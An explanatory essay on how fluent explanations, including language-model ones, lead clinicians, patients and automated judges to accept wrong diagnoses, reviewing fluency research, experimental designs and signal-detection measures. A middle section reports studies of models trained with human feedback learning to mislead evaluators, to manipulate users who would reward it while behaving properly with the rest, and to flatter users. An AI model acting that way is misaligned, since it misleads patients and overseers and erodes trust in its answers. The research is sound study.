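# Well-written explanations and wrong diagnoses: how clinicians and automated judges are misled

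## Why readers believe well-written medical text

A medical explanation is text that gives the reasons for a diagnosis. Doctors write these explanations in case notes, referral letters and replies to patients, and AI language models such as GPT and Gemini now write them too. Since the 1970s, psychologists have gathered evidence that people believe a statement more readily when it is easy to take in, and that they may approve of empty content if it is presented engagingly. This is a practical problem in medicine because an explanation can be clear, confident and well organised even when the diagnosis is wrong.

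In one invented case, a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain. His electrocardiogram shows the pattern of a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart, and a blood test shows damage to the heart muscle. A language model given the notes produces a tidy paragraph that attributes all three findings to a clot in the right coronary artery, cites his age and blood pressure as making this likely, and recommends anti-clotting drugs at once. Every finding in the paragraph is in the notes, but it omits another recorded there, a much lower blood pressure in one arm than in the other, which a coronary clot does not explain. The man actually has a tear in the wall of his aorta that has spread to the opening of the same artery and cut off its blood supply, and anti-clotting drugs could kill him. Emergency doctors know well that such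 a tear can be mistaken for a coronary clot.

The diagnosis here, a heart attack caused by a clot, is wrong. Diagnostic correctness means agreement with a reference diagnosis fixed independently of the text, in this case by a scan. The reasons given still form a plausible explanation, which is coherent, case-specific support for an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Fluency is how easy a text is to read and follow, whatever its truth. An editor could change only the fluency by putting the same reasons into clumsy sentences. Persuasiveness is how far a text moves a reader towards accepting its conclusion, so a researcher has to measure the change in acceptance and cannot infer it from the style.

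Patients use medical text to decide whether to see a doctor, and how soon. Clinicians use it to decide which test to order or which drug to give. Automated judges are a newer kind of reader: language models that score or accept another system's answers in place of a human grader. Their verdicts determine which medical systems look accurate. Developers may give the judge a reference answer, the known correct diagnosis, but patients and clinicians seldom have one when they need it.

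### From easy reading to belief

Psychologists usually explain the effect by how easy the text is to process. As people read a sentence, they have a faint feeling of ease or difficulty, which Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, call processing fluency. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list strong contrast between print and background, readable handwriting, a legible font, clear sound and a familiar accent among the sources of ease. Rhyme, coherence and earlier exposure to the same statement also produce it. Readers cannot easily tell where the ease came from, so they attribute it to the content and judge the content more likely to be true.

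The effect of ease on belief is clearest when statements are repeated. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, which Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants heard forty statements, such as that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). In a later session they heard forty statements, twenty of them repeated, and rated the repeated ones higher than the new ones. The effect also appears for repeated statements that participants do not recognise, so it does not depend on remembering them. In 1992, Begg and colleagues had a male and a female source present statements and told participants that everything from one of the two was false. Participants later judged those supposedly false statements true more often than new statements, because they had forgotten the warning but still found the statements easy to process.

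If people believe text more when it is easy to read, the source of that ease should not matter. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested this with text colour, which has no bearing on whether a statement is true. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out well against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. Participants judged the less visible statements true at about chance level, and the highly visible ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at roughly 0.13 of a standard deviation.

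Later work has supported the effect of repetition on belief more than the effect of colour contrast. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, retested colour contrast in two online studies. Earlier researchers had reported a particularly strong effect when an easy statement follows a run of harder ones and so surprises the reader. Aktepe and Heck found no effect of contrast on judged truth, with or without the surprise, even though participants read the high-contrast statements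 faster, which showed that the contrast had made reading easier.

Hansen and Wänke (2010) tested something closer to prose style than contrast or repetition by varying the wording of trivia. Their participants believed "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" more than the same claim with "is by" in place of the concrete verb "wrote". (Both versions are false, because Lessing wrote the play.) Across all the statements, concrete wording raised belief by 0.48 standard deviations, an estimate from only 46 people. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with about five times as many participants and advice from one of the original researchers. They found effects of 0.08 standard deviations in classrooms in Britain and the United States and 0.11 online, neither reliably different from zero.

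The best-supported of these effects depends on repetition, but a clinician usually reads an explanation only once. The evidence that better wording raises belief on a single reading is much weaker, at least for isolated facts the reader knows nothing about. Unlike an isolated fact, an explanation gives reasons, and a reader can mistake well-written reasons for sound ones.

### An empty lecture and irrelevant neuroscience

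In the best-known experiment on delivery, *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on mathematical game theory as applied to physician education. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on the application of mathematics to human behaviour. According to *Significance*, a statistics magazine, the first audience consisted of psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes a script full of contradictions, errors of logic and meaningless references to unrelated topics, which the actor delivered with warmth, humour and a fine voice. He answered questions afterwards in the same way. Three groups, 55 people in all, filled in a short questionnaire. Each group gave more favourable answers than unfavourable ones, and nobody realised that the lecture was a hoax.

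The questionnaire supports a weaker conclusion than the one people often draw from this study, that style can fool experts. As David Walker pointed out in an editorial in the teaching journal ergo, it asked whether the lecturer seemed interested in the subject, used enough examples and presented the material in an interesting way. He did all of these things, so favourable answers were fair. Over 90% also said that he had stimulated their thinking, but no item asked what they had learned or whether they had understood. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to new samples of students and added a question about learning. Each sample again gave the lecture high ratings, but the students did not believe that they had learned from it, although they had enjoyed it.

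Later experiments varied content and delivery separately, which makes them more informative than the original. In one, whose abstract the magazine Discover reprinted, 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-item test on it. Their ratings rose and fell with the amount of content when the delivery was flat, but did not follow the content at all when the delivery was highly engaging. Williams and Ware found the same in 1976. According to Knight's summary, they used three levels of content and two of expressiveness, and students learned about the test either before or after the lecture. In the experiment with 207 students, however, those who saw the engaging lectures also scored higher on the test, so good delivery helped them learn even though it made their ratings a poor measure of the lecture's content. The same problem with ratings arises when patients or physicians are asked to rate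 medical answers.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues tested whether readers would accept a bad argument, which none of the Dr Fox experiments had done. They wrote short descriptions of psychological phenomena and gave each either a good explanation, the one that researchers in the field accept, or a bad one, typically a circular restatement of the phenomenon. They then added a logically irrelevant phrase about brain scans or brain regions to half the explanations of each kind. This design separates the effect of an explanation's quality from the effect of the added neuroscience. The readers were 81 people without training, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 experts.

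All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations markedly more satisfying to the untrained readers and to the students, despite the students' course in neuroscience. It did not have this effect on the experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) later replicated the basic effect with other students. Michael and colleagues (2013) tested the related belief that a picture of a brain makes an article more convincing, but found almost no effect over a long series of attempts.

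Expertise may not protect a doctor against a well-written wrong diagnosis. Weisberg's experts knew the neuroscience and could see immediately that it was irrelevant, but a general physician who reads a confident paragraph about a rare metabolic disease may be closer to the position of the students. The added phrases also made the explanations longer, so length itself is a possible cause.

### Longer and more persuasive machine explanations

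In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, and asked them to estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the explanations that the models produced by default. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to express doubt where the model's internal probabilities were low, participants' estimates moved closer to the truth.

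Confidence alone doesn't show what people will decide. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions. The researchers recruited 320 people online and gave each of them 20 short profiles, either of school students who might pass or fail a course or of adults whose income might be above or below a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4o had predicted the outcome for each profile and was right for about two thirds of the students and three quarters of the adults. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation that the model had been asked to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were of similar length and reading difficulty. After each choice, participants learned whether they had been right.

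Accuracy was statistically the same with every kind of explanation and with none, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that it would fall as persuasion increased. But reliance, the share of trials on which people followed the machine, was significantly higher with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The milder persuasive style came close to the same result, and reliance fell again with the extreme style. Persuasive language therefore added nothing to the effect of a neutral explanation, and too much of it may have put people off.

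Relying more on a mostly correct machine did not make people more accurate, because much of the added reliance fell on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to distrust it. People who also saw an explanation were less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones (discrimination, in the language of signal detection) and readier to accept predictions in general. About 30% of participants beat the machine's accuracy with the bare prediction or the neutral explanation, compared with 23% or 24% with the persuasive ones, though this gap could be chance. These last analyses were exploratory, and the participants were lay people guessing incomes and grades from a table of about twelve attributes. A clinician can draw on far more knowledge when judging a case.

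In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland four health texts, presented as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. They kept length, structure and information as similar as they could across formats. Two texts were true and two were false, including one that denied that most people with high blood pressure need medication. Participants rated the texts' credibility on a five-point scale. Format made no difference to the ratings of the true texts, but the false ones averaged 2.17 as an article, 2.56 as a chatbot conversation and 2.83 as a forum post.

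Readers found false medical claims more credible when they seemed to come from a chatbot than from an article. Machine fluency is a poor explanation, because readers found the false claims even more credible in a forum post. The forum page also showed a username that suggested health expertise, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, so any of these features could be responsible. The study used only four texts, so the peculiarities of a single claim could also have affected the ratings. In every format, readers still rated the true texts as more credible than the false ones.

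### When ease is a reasonable guide

Everything so far makes trust in fluent text look like a plain mistake. Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is often justified, and their argument deserves to be set out, because it also shows where the justification stops. They count a cue as reliable if the beliefs it produces are true more often than chance. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fluent statement is true is

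P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They mainly consider repetition, and assume that hearing a statement again makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The two fluency terms then cancel, leaving P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. If that share is above one half, believing fluent statements is more accurate than guessing.

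Reber and Unkelbach have reasons to think that well over half of the statements people encounter are true. Speakers mostly say what they believe. A fact also has one true version and countless false ones, so people should encounter the true version more often. One check of cancer information on Wikipedia and in a US National Cancer Institute database found errors in under 2% of it. A reviewer of their paper objected that if one counts every possible statement, and supposes that one in a thousand is true, the probability that a fluent statement is true can drop to about a quarter. Reber and Unkelbach answer that only statements a person has actually encountered matter to that person. This is a fair answer, but it makes their defence of trusting fluent statements depend on how reliable a person's sources are.

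People also seem able to learn when the cue fails. In an experiment by Unkelbach (2007), participants practised on statements of known truth in which all the easy-to-read ones were false. Afterwards they judged hard-to-read statements truer than easy ones, and they applied the reversed rule to repetition although they had learned it from colour contrast. A reviewer of Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis argues, in the journal's published *Peer Review File* (2026), that ease goes with coherence, agreement among people and fit with what one already knows, which are all decent signs of truth. According to the reviewer, readers go wrong because they cannot tell this ease from the ease that a good font produces.

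Once the fluency terms cancel, fluency provides no information about whether a particular statement is true, which matters a great deal for diagnosis. Reber and Unkelbach give an example in which 90% of fluent statements are true and people accept 60% of them, regardless of truth. These people are right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), but would be right 90% of the time if they believed every statement. Trusting fluency is "justified" here only because most fluent statements are true, and fluency doesn't help readers find the one in ten that is false.

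Good writing can help readers judge a diagnosis only if correct diagnoses tend to be explained better than wrong ones. This is a fair assumption with human authors, since a doctor who has not understood a case will often write a muddled note about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 diagnoses are correct, and that doctors write convincing notes for 70% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones. Then 56 convincing notes have a correct diagnosis and 7 have a wrong one, so the diagnosis is right in 89% of convincing notes but only 65% of unconvincing ones. In that case, it is sensible for readers to trust convincing notes more.

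### When the writer is a machine

If a language model is as accurate as the doctors, with 80 correct diagnoses out of 100, but writes convincingly about 95% of its cases whether it is right or wrong, then 76 of its 95 convincing explanations support a correct diagnosis. That is 80%, the same accuracy the reader would have expected before reading them. Writing quality no longer helps the reader spot wrong diagnoses, but the reader may keep relying on it out of habit, because decades of reading human authors have taught them that clear writing goes with understanding.

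A model may hedge more when it is unsure, and Steyvers and colleagues showed that developers can make the wording follow the model's own probabilities. But the default wording can still mislead readers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026), a conceptual paper without data of its own, points out that a chatbot's answer can mix well-supported, weakly supported and invented statements in one paragraph. Human authors tend to change their tone when they move from what they know to what they are guessing. When the chatbot's tone stays the same, readers who cannot see the evidence may base their confidence on the presentation.

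Training can make this worse. Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Raters reward answers that look correct to them. When they can check an answer, the ones that look correct usually are. When they lack the time or knowledge to check, the model can raise its score by becoming either more accurate or more convincing, and becoming more convincing may be easier.

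Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models in the usual way on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems, and gave human evaluators a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, the evaluators approved more answers, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs, although nobody had asked the models to deceive. The models were small even for 2024 and the evaluators had little time, so the figures are weak evidence about present systems. However, clinicians in a busy clinic also have little time to judge what they read.

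Later work found the same pressure elsewhere. Williams and colleagues trained models to win the approval of simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models learned to manipulate the users who would reward it, even when only 2% of users would, and behaved properly with the rest, which makes the manipulation hard to find by sampling conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. The company said one likely cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

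Developers could instead reward a model when its diagnosis matches a reference answer, regardless of what anyone thinks of the prose. They already train models this way in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. This removes the incentive to win approval for a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't check the reasons, because a correct diagnosis earns the same reward whatever explanation accompanies it. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation reflects what actually determined the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

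## How an experiment can separate the writing from the diagnosis

Researchers often collect medical answers as people and machines happen to write them, and ask readers which they prefer. The results are hard to interpret because answers that differ in their writing usually differ in other ways too. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. They found the language model's answers slightly clearer than the physicians' (4.8 against 4.6), but also much more complete (4.5 against 3.4) and more empathetic (4.1 against 3.2), and they thought the physicians' answers were too short. A patient who preferred the model's answers could have been responding to any of these differences. According to a review of such studies, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*,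 models' answers tend to be longer than physicians', so the same problem affects many comparisons.

Better-written answers may be right more often, so readers who accept them may be recognising good diagnoses. Readers may also react to who they think wrote the answer. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, researchers randomly assigned people to read an answer from a chatbot or a physician, and separately varied whether they labelled it as a chatbot's or a physician's. This separates the effect of the text from the effect of the label, but the two texts still differ in length, content and tone.

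In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) tried to vary tone. They showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. An AI tool had written the answers to be confident or tentative, accurate or inaccurate, and with or without a disclaimer. Fifteen answers were too few to cover every combination for each complaint, and everyone saw them in the same order. Denecke and Gabarron, rather than clinicians, decided which answers were accurate.

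Readers also did not notice the change of tone. In a simple average of the published ratings, they gave the "confident" answers 4.87 out of 7 for sounding confident and the "tentative" ones 4.98. Accurate answers averaged 5.36 and inaccurate ones 4.05, so perceived confidence was related to accuracy but hardly at all to the intended tone. We can therefore learn little from the study about how a confident tone affects readers.

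### Changing one thing at a time

A cleaner experiment shows the same answer with and without an explanation. In the invented case of the man with a torn aorta, one group of doctors would read only "heart attack caused by a clot", and another would read the same words followed by the tidy paragraph of reasons. The patient and the diagnosis are identical, so any difference in acceptance must come from the paragraph. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this design with automated judges. The design can't show which property of the paragraph mattered, because an explanation adds evidence, argument and length as well as fluent sentences.

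Control texts can help show what persuades readers. A generic explanation sounds like reasoning but would fit any patient, and a mismatched one comes from a different case. If readers respond to the real explanation but not to a generic one, then having a paragraph to read is not enough to persuade them. Ideally the control would be as well written as the real explanation, but this is difficult to arrange. When Cai and colleagues had people rate a sample of their texts for readability, the generic ones scored 3.2 out of 5 and the real ones about 4.7, so the generic control removed some of the good writing along with the support for the answer. Mismatched explanations have a different drawback, because a doctor who reads about another patient's condition may conclude that the system is broken and reject its diagnosis for that reason.

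Other experimenters vary the correctness of the diagnosis and the correctness of the explanation independently. The four resulting combinations, which include a right diagnosis with faulty reasons and a wrong diagnosis with accurate reasons, show whether readers react to mistakes in the conclusion or in the reasoning. Models do not readily produce all four. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with radiologists in which the step-by-step format never produced a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation. An experimenter could write the missing texts by hand, but would then be testing something the model would not have written.

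It is also unclear what would count as a correct explanation of a wrong diagnosis. Every finding in the paragraph about the clot is true, so a rater who checks statements one by one would pass it. A rater who asks whether it accounts for all the patient's findings would fail it, because it leaves out the difference in blood pressure between his arms. Two trials could therefore use the same labels to mean different things.

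Researchers can also plant an error in otherwise good advice. They might change one recommendation in a sound discharge note, so that the wrong version reads as well as the right one. Readers then cannot use the quality of the prose to spot the error, and the researchers know exactly which error readers should catch. This measures how well people detect errors in well-written advice, but it does not show whether the good writing made detection harder, since nobody reads a badly written version. Planted errors may also differ from a model's own. When a model gives the wrong diagnosis, its whole explanation usually supports that diagnosis, whereas a planted error may conflict with the surrounding text and so be easier to notice.

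Researchers can also ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice, then let the doctor change it. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a doctor who reads the paragraph and diagnoses a clot would have done so anyway. Dermatologists followed this procedure in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases, or 86%, so the advice misled them in the other 14%.

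Asking for a diagnosis first has a drawback, because people who have committed to an answer are hard to move in either direction. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten sets of human decisions made with and without AI, four of them medical. People whose first answer conflicted with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, and they resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. The researchers compared this with what a second person, who had not seen the advice, would have chosen when the first person and the AI disagreed. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. A trial that asks for a diagnosis first may therefore underestimate how far the same text would sway a doctor who read it from the start.

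Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. A trial can avoid this problem by showing one group the advice immediately and giving another group none. The unaided group then shows how many of the advised doctors would have made the same mistake on their own, though not which ones.

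### Rewriting the style and keeping the claims

None of these designs isolates the effect of the writing. To do that, a researcher needs to present the same diagnosis and reasons in both better and worse prose. But wording and content are hard to separate. An editor who changes "this may be a clot" to "this is a clot" makes the sentence crisper but also makes the claim stronger.

Language models, the obvious tool for rewriting text in bulk, make such changes without being asked. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies how they distort certainty when they paraphrase, with tests that include the findings sections of 800 chest X-ray reports. A related benchmark, *Possible or Definite?* (2026), measures whether rewrites of clinical text preserve diagnostic uncertainty. One of its prompts tells the model not to add facts or turn hedged statements into definite ones.

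In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed scientific texts through a long chain of AI rewrites. Readers rated the results 0.5 to 1.0 points more credible than the originals on a seven-point scale, whether the original had been hedged or assertive. Smoother prose may explain some of that gain, but the rewrites also removed hedges, so readers were partly judging different claims. What readers said they would do did not change as much.

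Careful experimenters check that the content has stayed the same and that the style has changed. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer review, the researchers rewrote 504 papers to sound more or less confident, or more or less like a native speaker. They scored each rewrite with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency between two texts, and got values between 0.895 and 0.982. Between 57% and 80% of the matched sentences were identical to the originals. To confirm that expressed confidence had changed, they counted boosters (words such as "clearly") and hedges (words such as "perhaps") per thousand words. Denecke and Gabarron's chatbot answers needed this second check, that the style had changed.

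An average consistency score can miss a single changed word, even when that word is the diagnosis. Human checking helps, but it has limits. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning, but disagreed about which claims had changed. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that few claims were affected, but they couldn't identify and remove the ones that were.

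Sometimes the checks show that a rewrite has changed too much. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), researchers rewrote genuine articles in a different style. The average length fell from 231 words to 139, and the rewrites scored only 0.52 out of 1 for keeping the names from the originals. A manual review found the key facts sufficiently intact in nine of ten articles, but the researchers declined to call the experiment a clean test of style, which seems right.

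Changing only the layout avoids most of this trouble. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), automated judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown, choosing it 73% to 97% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. However, layout is a small part of good writing, and an expert's explanation can be persuasive without headings.

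Few experiments rewrite medical text while keeping its claims. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes one of the closest examples. Lay readers saw arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. When the arguments were easy to understand, readers agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgment, and felt less need to consult an expert, although the underlying science was just as complex. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* lists several later experiments with similar results. Some of the extra agreement may be reasonable, since understanding an argument gives a reader more grounds for accepting it. The readers were also judging general claims rather than a particular patient's case.

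The best-known experiment with expert readers tested spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the trial results justify. Boutron and colleagues (2014) took 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had found no statistically significant benefit on their main measure but were written as if they had. They rewrote each abstract without spin, kept its length within 25 words of the original, and replaced the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B". Clinicians and researchers in oncology then rated the abstracts from 0 to 10. According to the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, they rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They did so even though they also rated the trials with spin as less rigorous.

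Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave the same pairs of abstracts to 22 language models, and spin raised every model's rating of the benefit by more than it had raised the experts'. The two versions in the one pair they print in full differ in content as well as style. The neutral version drops the "clinical benefit" rates, adds figures for deaths and for time to treatment failure, and changes the conclusion from "at least as effective" to "not more effective". The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of wording, interpretation and choice of facts.

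*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of spin on patients and caregivers, again using texts about treatments. The review found that even in research on spin, only 2 of 35 reports examined its effect on readers. None of these experiments ran the direct test, which would give clinicians a wrong diagnosis supported by the same reasons in good and bad prose.

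### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, who were mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. An experiment should therefore include both correct and wrong diagnoses and record which ones people accept.

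Call the share of correct diagnoses that a reader accepts H, and the share of wrong ones F, the false acceptance rate. Signal detection theory treats the reader as forming an impression of how well supported each diagnosis is, and accepting it if the impression is strong enough. Correct diagnoses make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the spread within each group. The acceptance threshold, written c, is the strength of impression the reader requires, measured from the midpoint between the averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

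d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A reader who accepts correct and wrong diagnoses equally often has a d′ of 0. The value of c is negative for a reader who accepts diagnoses readily and positive for a strict one.

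In an invented example, a reader sees 100 correct and 100 wrong diagnoses, each with a plain explanation, and accepts 80 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, d′ is 1.09 and c is about −0.29. An editor then polishes all the explanations, and the reader accepts 90 of the correct diagnoses and 57 of the wrong ones.

| | Plain explanations | Polished explanations |
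|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses accepted (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted (F) | 40% | 57% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.29 | −0.73 |
| Accuracy when 50% of diagnoses are right | 70% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy when 90% of diagnoses are right | 78% | 85.3% |

The polish has hardly changed how well the reader tells right diagnoses from wrong ones, but it has made the reader accept both on weaker support. Its effect on overall accuracy depends on p, the share of diagnoses that are right. Overall accuracy is p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F). The polish raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on the right diagnoses and lowers it by 17 on the wrong ones, so overall accuracy rises when more than 63% of the diagnoses are right.

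In a clinic with 1,000 cases and a model that is right in 900 of them, the reader would wrongly reject 90 correct diagnoses instead of 180, but would accept 57 wrong ones instead of 40. The reader's accuracy rises by more than seven percentage points, while the number of wrong diagnoses accepted rises by over 40%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Rejecting a correct diagnosis may lead to an unnecessary scan, but accepting the diagnosis of a clot in the man with the torn aorta could kill him.

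The same base-rate effect occurs outside medicine. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of AI assessments of building damage, warns that a lenient threshold can raise accuracy on a test set full of badly damaged buildings, even if discrimination gets worse. A lower threshold is sometimes justified, though. In Berger and colleagues' mathematical model of advice-taking, accepting more advice helps people when the machine is more accurate than they are and can hurt them when it is less accurate. Accuracy can also stay level while discrimination and the threshold both change, as it did when Marusich and colleagues' participants guessed grades and incomes.

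The formulas assume that impressions follow bell curves of equal width for correct and wrong diagnoses, which may not be true. They also fail when a reader accepts all or none of a group, because z is then infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds half a case to the number accepted and one to the total, so 100 out of 100 becomes 99.5%.

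Small samples are a more serious problem. With 100 diagnoses of each kind, the standard error of each d′ in the example is about 0.2. If the two sets of judgments were independent, the true change in d′ could easily be half a unit in either direction. The estimate of c is twice as precise. An experiment of this size could therefore detect the fall in the threshold but miss a substantial loss of discrimination. Finding no clear change in d′ would not prove that it stayed the same.

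### Testing only on failures

Because accepting a wrong diagnosis is the dangerous error, some researchers test only on wrong answers. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* and *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, describe a study of 20 language models with more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing false health information. Some prompts used real discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted. The researchers posed each prompt once in neutral form and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning. This design shows which kinds of argument lead a model to accept more false claims. It gives F under each framing, but it cannot give H.

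Without H, a lenient judge looks the same as one that cannot tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Suppose two automated judges each accept 57 of 100 wrong diagnoses. One also accepts 90 of 100 correct ones, which gives the d′ of 1.11 in the table. The other accepts 57 of 100 correct ones and has a d′ of 0. Developers could improve the lenient judge by making it stricter. If they moved its threshold to 0, it would reject 28 more of the wrong diagnoses and 19 more of the correct ones. The other judge would reject correct and wrong diagnoses at the same rate wherever they set its threshold.

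The same ambiguity affects any change over time or between conditions. If polishing the explanations raises F from 40% to 57%, the cause could be a lower threshold, as in the table. But if H stays at 80%, d′ falls from 1.09 to 0.67, which means the polish has damaged the reader's judgment. An experiment that uses only wrong answers cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

The choice of cases also affects the result. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants who saw a model's answer without an explanation or sources agreed with it 78% of the time when it was wrong and 67% of the time when it was right, a d′ of about −0.33. The researchers attributed this to their choice of questions and did not expect it to hold in general. A collection of medical failures carries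 the same risk if someone picked the cases because they had already fooled a doctor or a judge. Readers may then accept a much larger share of these cases than they would of wrong diagnoses in ordinary practice.

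## What patients and physicians say when they rate medical answers

When readers rate a medical answer for quality, completeness or trustworthiness, their ratings measure how credible they find it. This is related to, but different from, whether they accept the diagnosis.

### A chatbot on a medical forum

In a 2023 study that later researchers still use as a starting point, Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 questions from a Reddit forum that physicians had already answered. According to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, an overview of AI in healthcare, licensed health professionals made 585 evaluations and preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6%. They also rated its answers higher for quality and empathy.

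The standard criticism is that the chatbot's answers were much longer, though a longer answer can also contain more of what the patient needs. For *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, coders who did not know who wrote each reply scored 65 of Ayers's pairs on three-point scales. The physicians' replies seemed far more hurried (2.42 against 1.11 for the chatbot's) and were less structured (1.29 against 2.04). They also contained less biomedical information (1.51 against 2.07), so readers who preferred the chatbot could have done so for its content as well as its style.

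In the same study, 1,454 lay people each read one answer. They rated their trust in the chatbot's text at 3.58 out of 5 when told that a chatbot had written it, and 3.94 when told that a physician had. The physicians' real replies got 2.76 and 3.12 under the same two labels. The chatbot's text therefore raised trust by 0.82 points, more than twice the 0.36 points added by the physician label. The researchers did not assess whether the advice was right.

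Length is fairly easy to control, though answers matched for length can still differ in structure and tone. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, took ten exchanges from patients' health records and asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human response.

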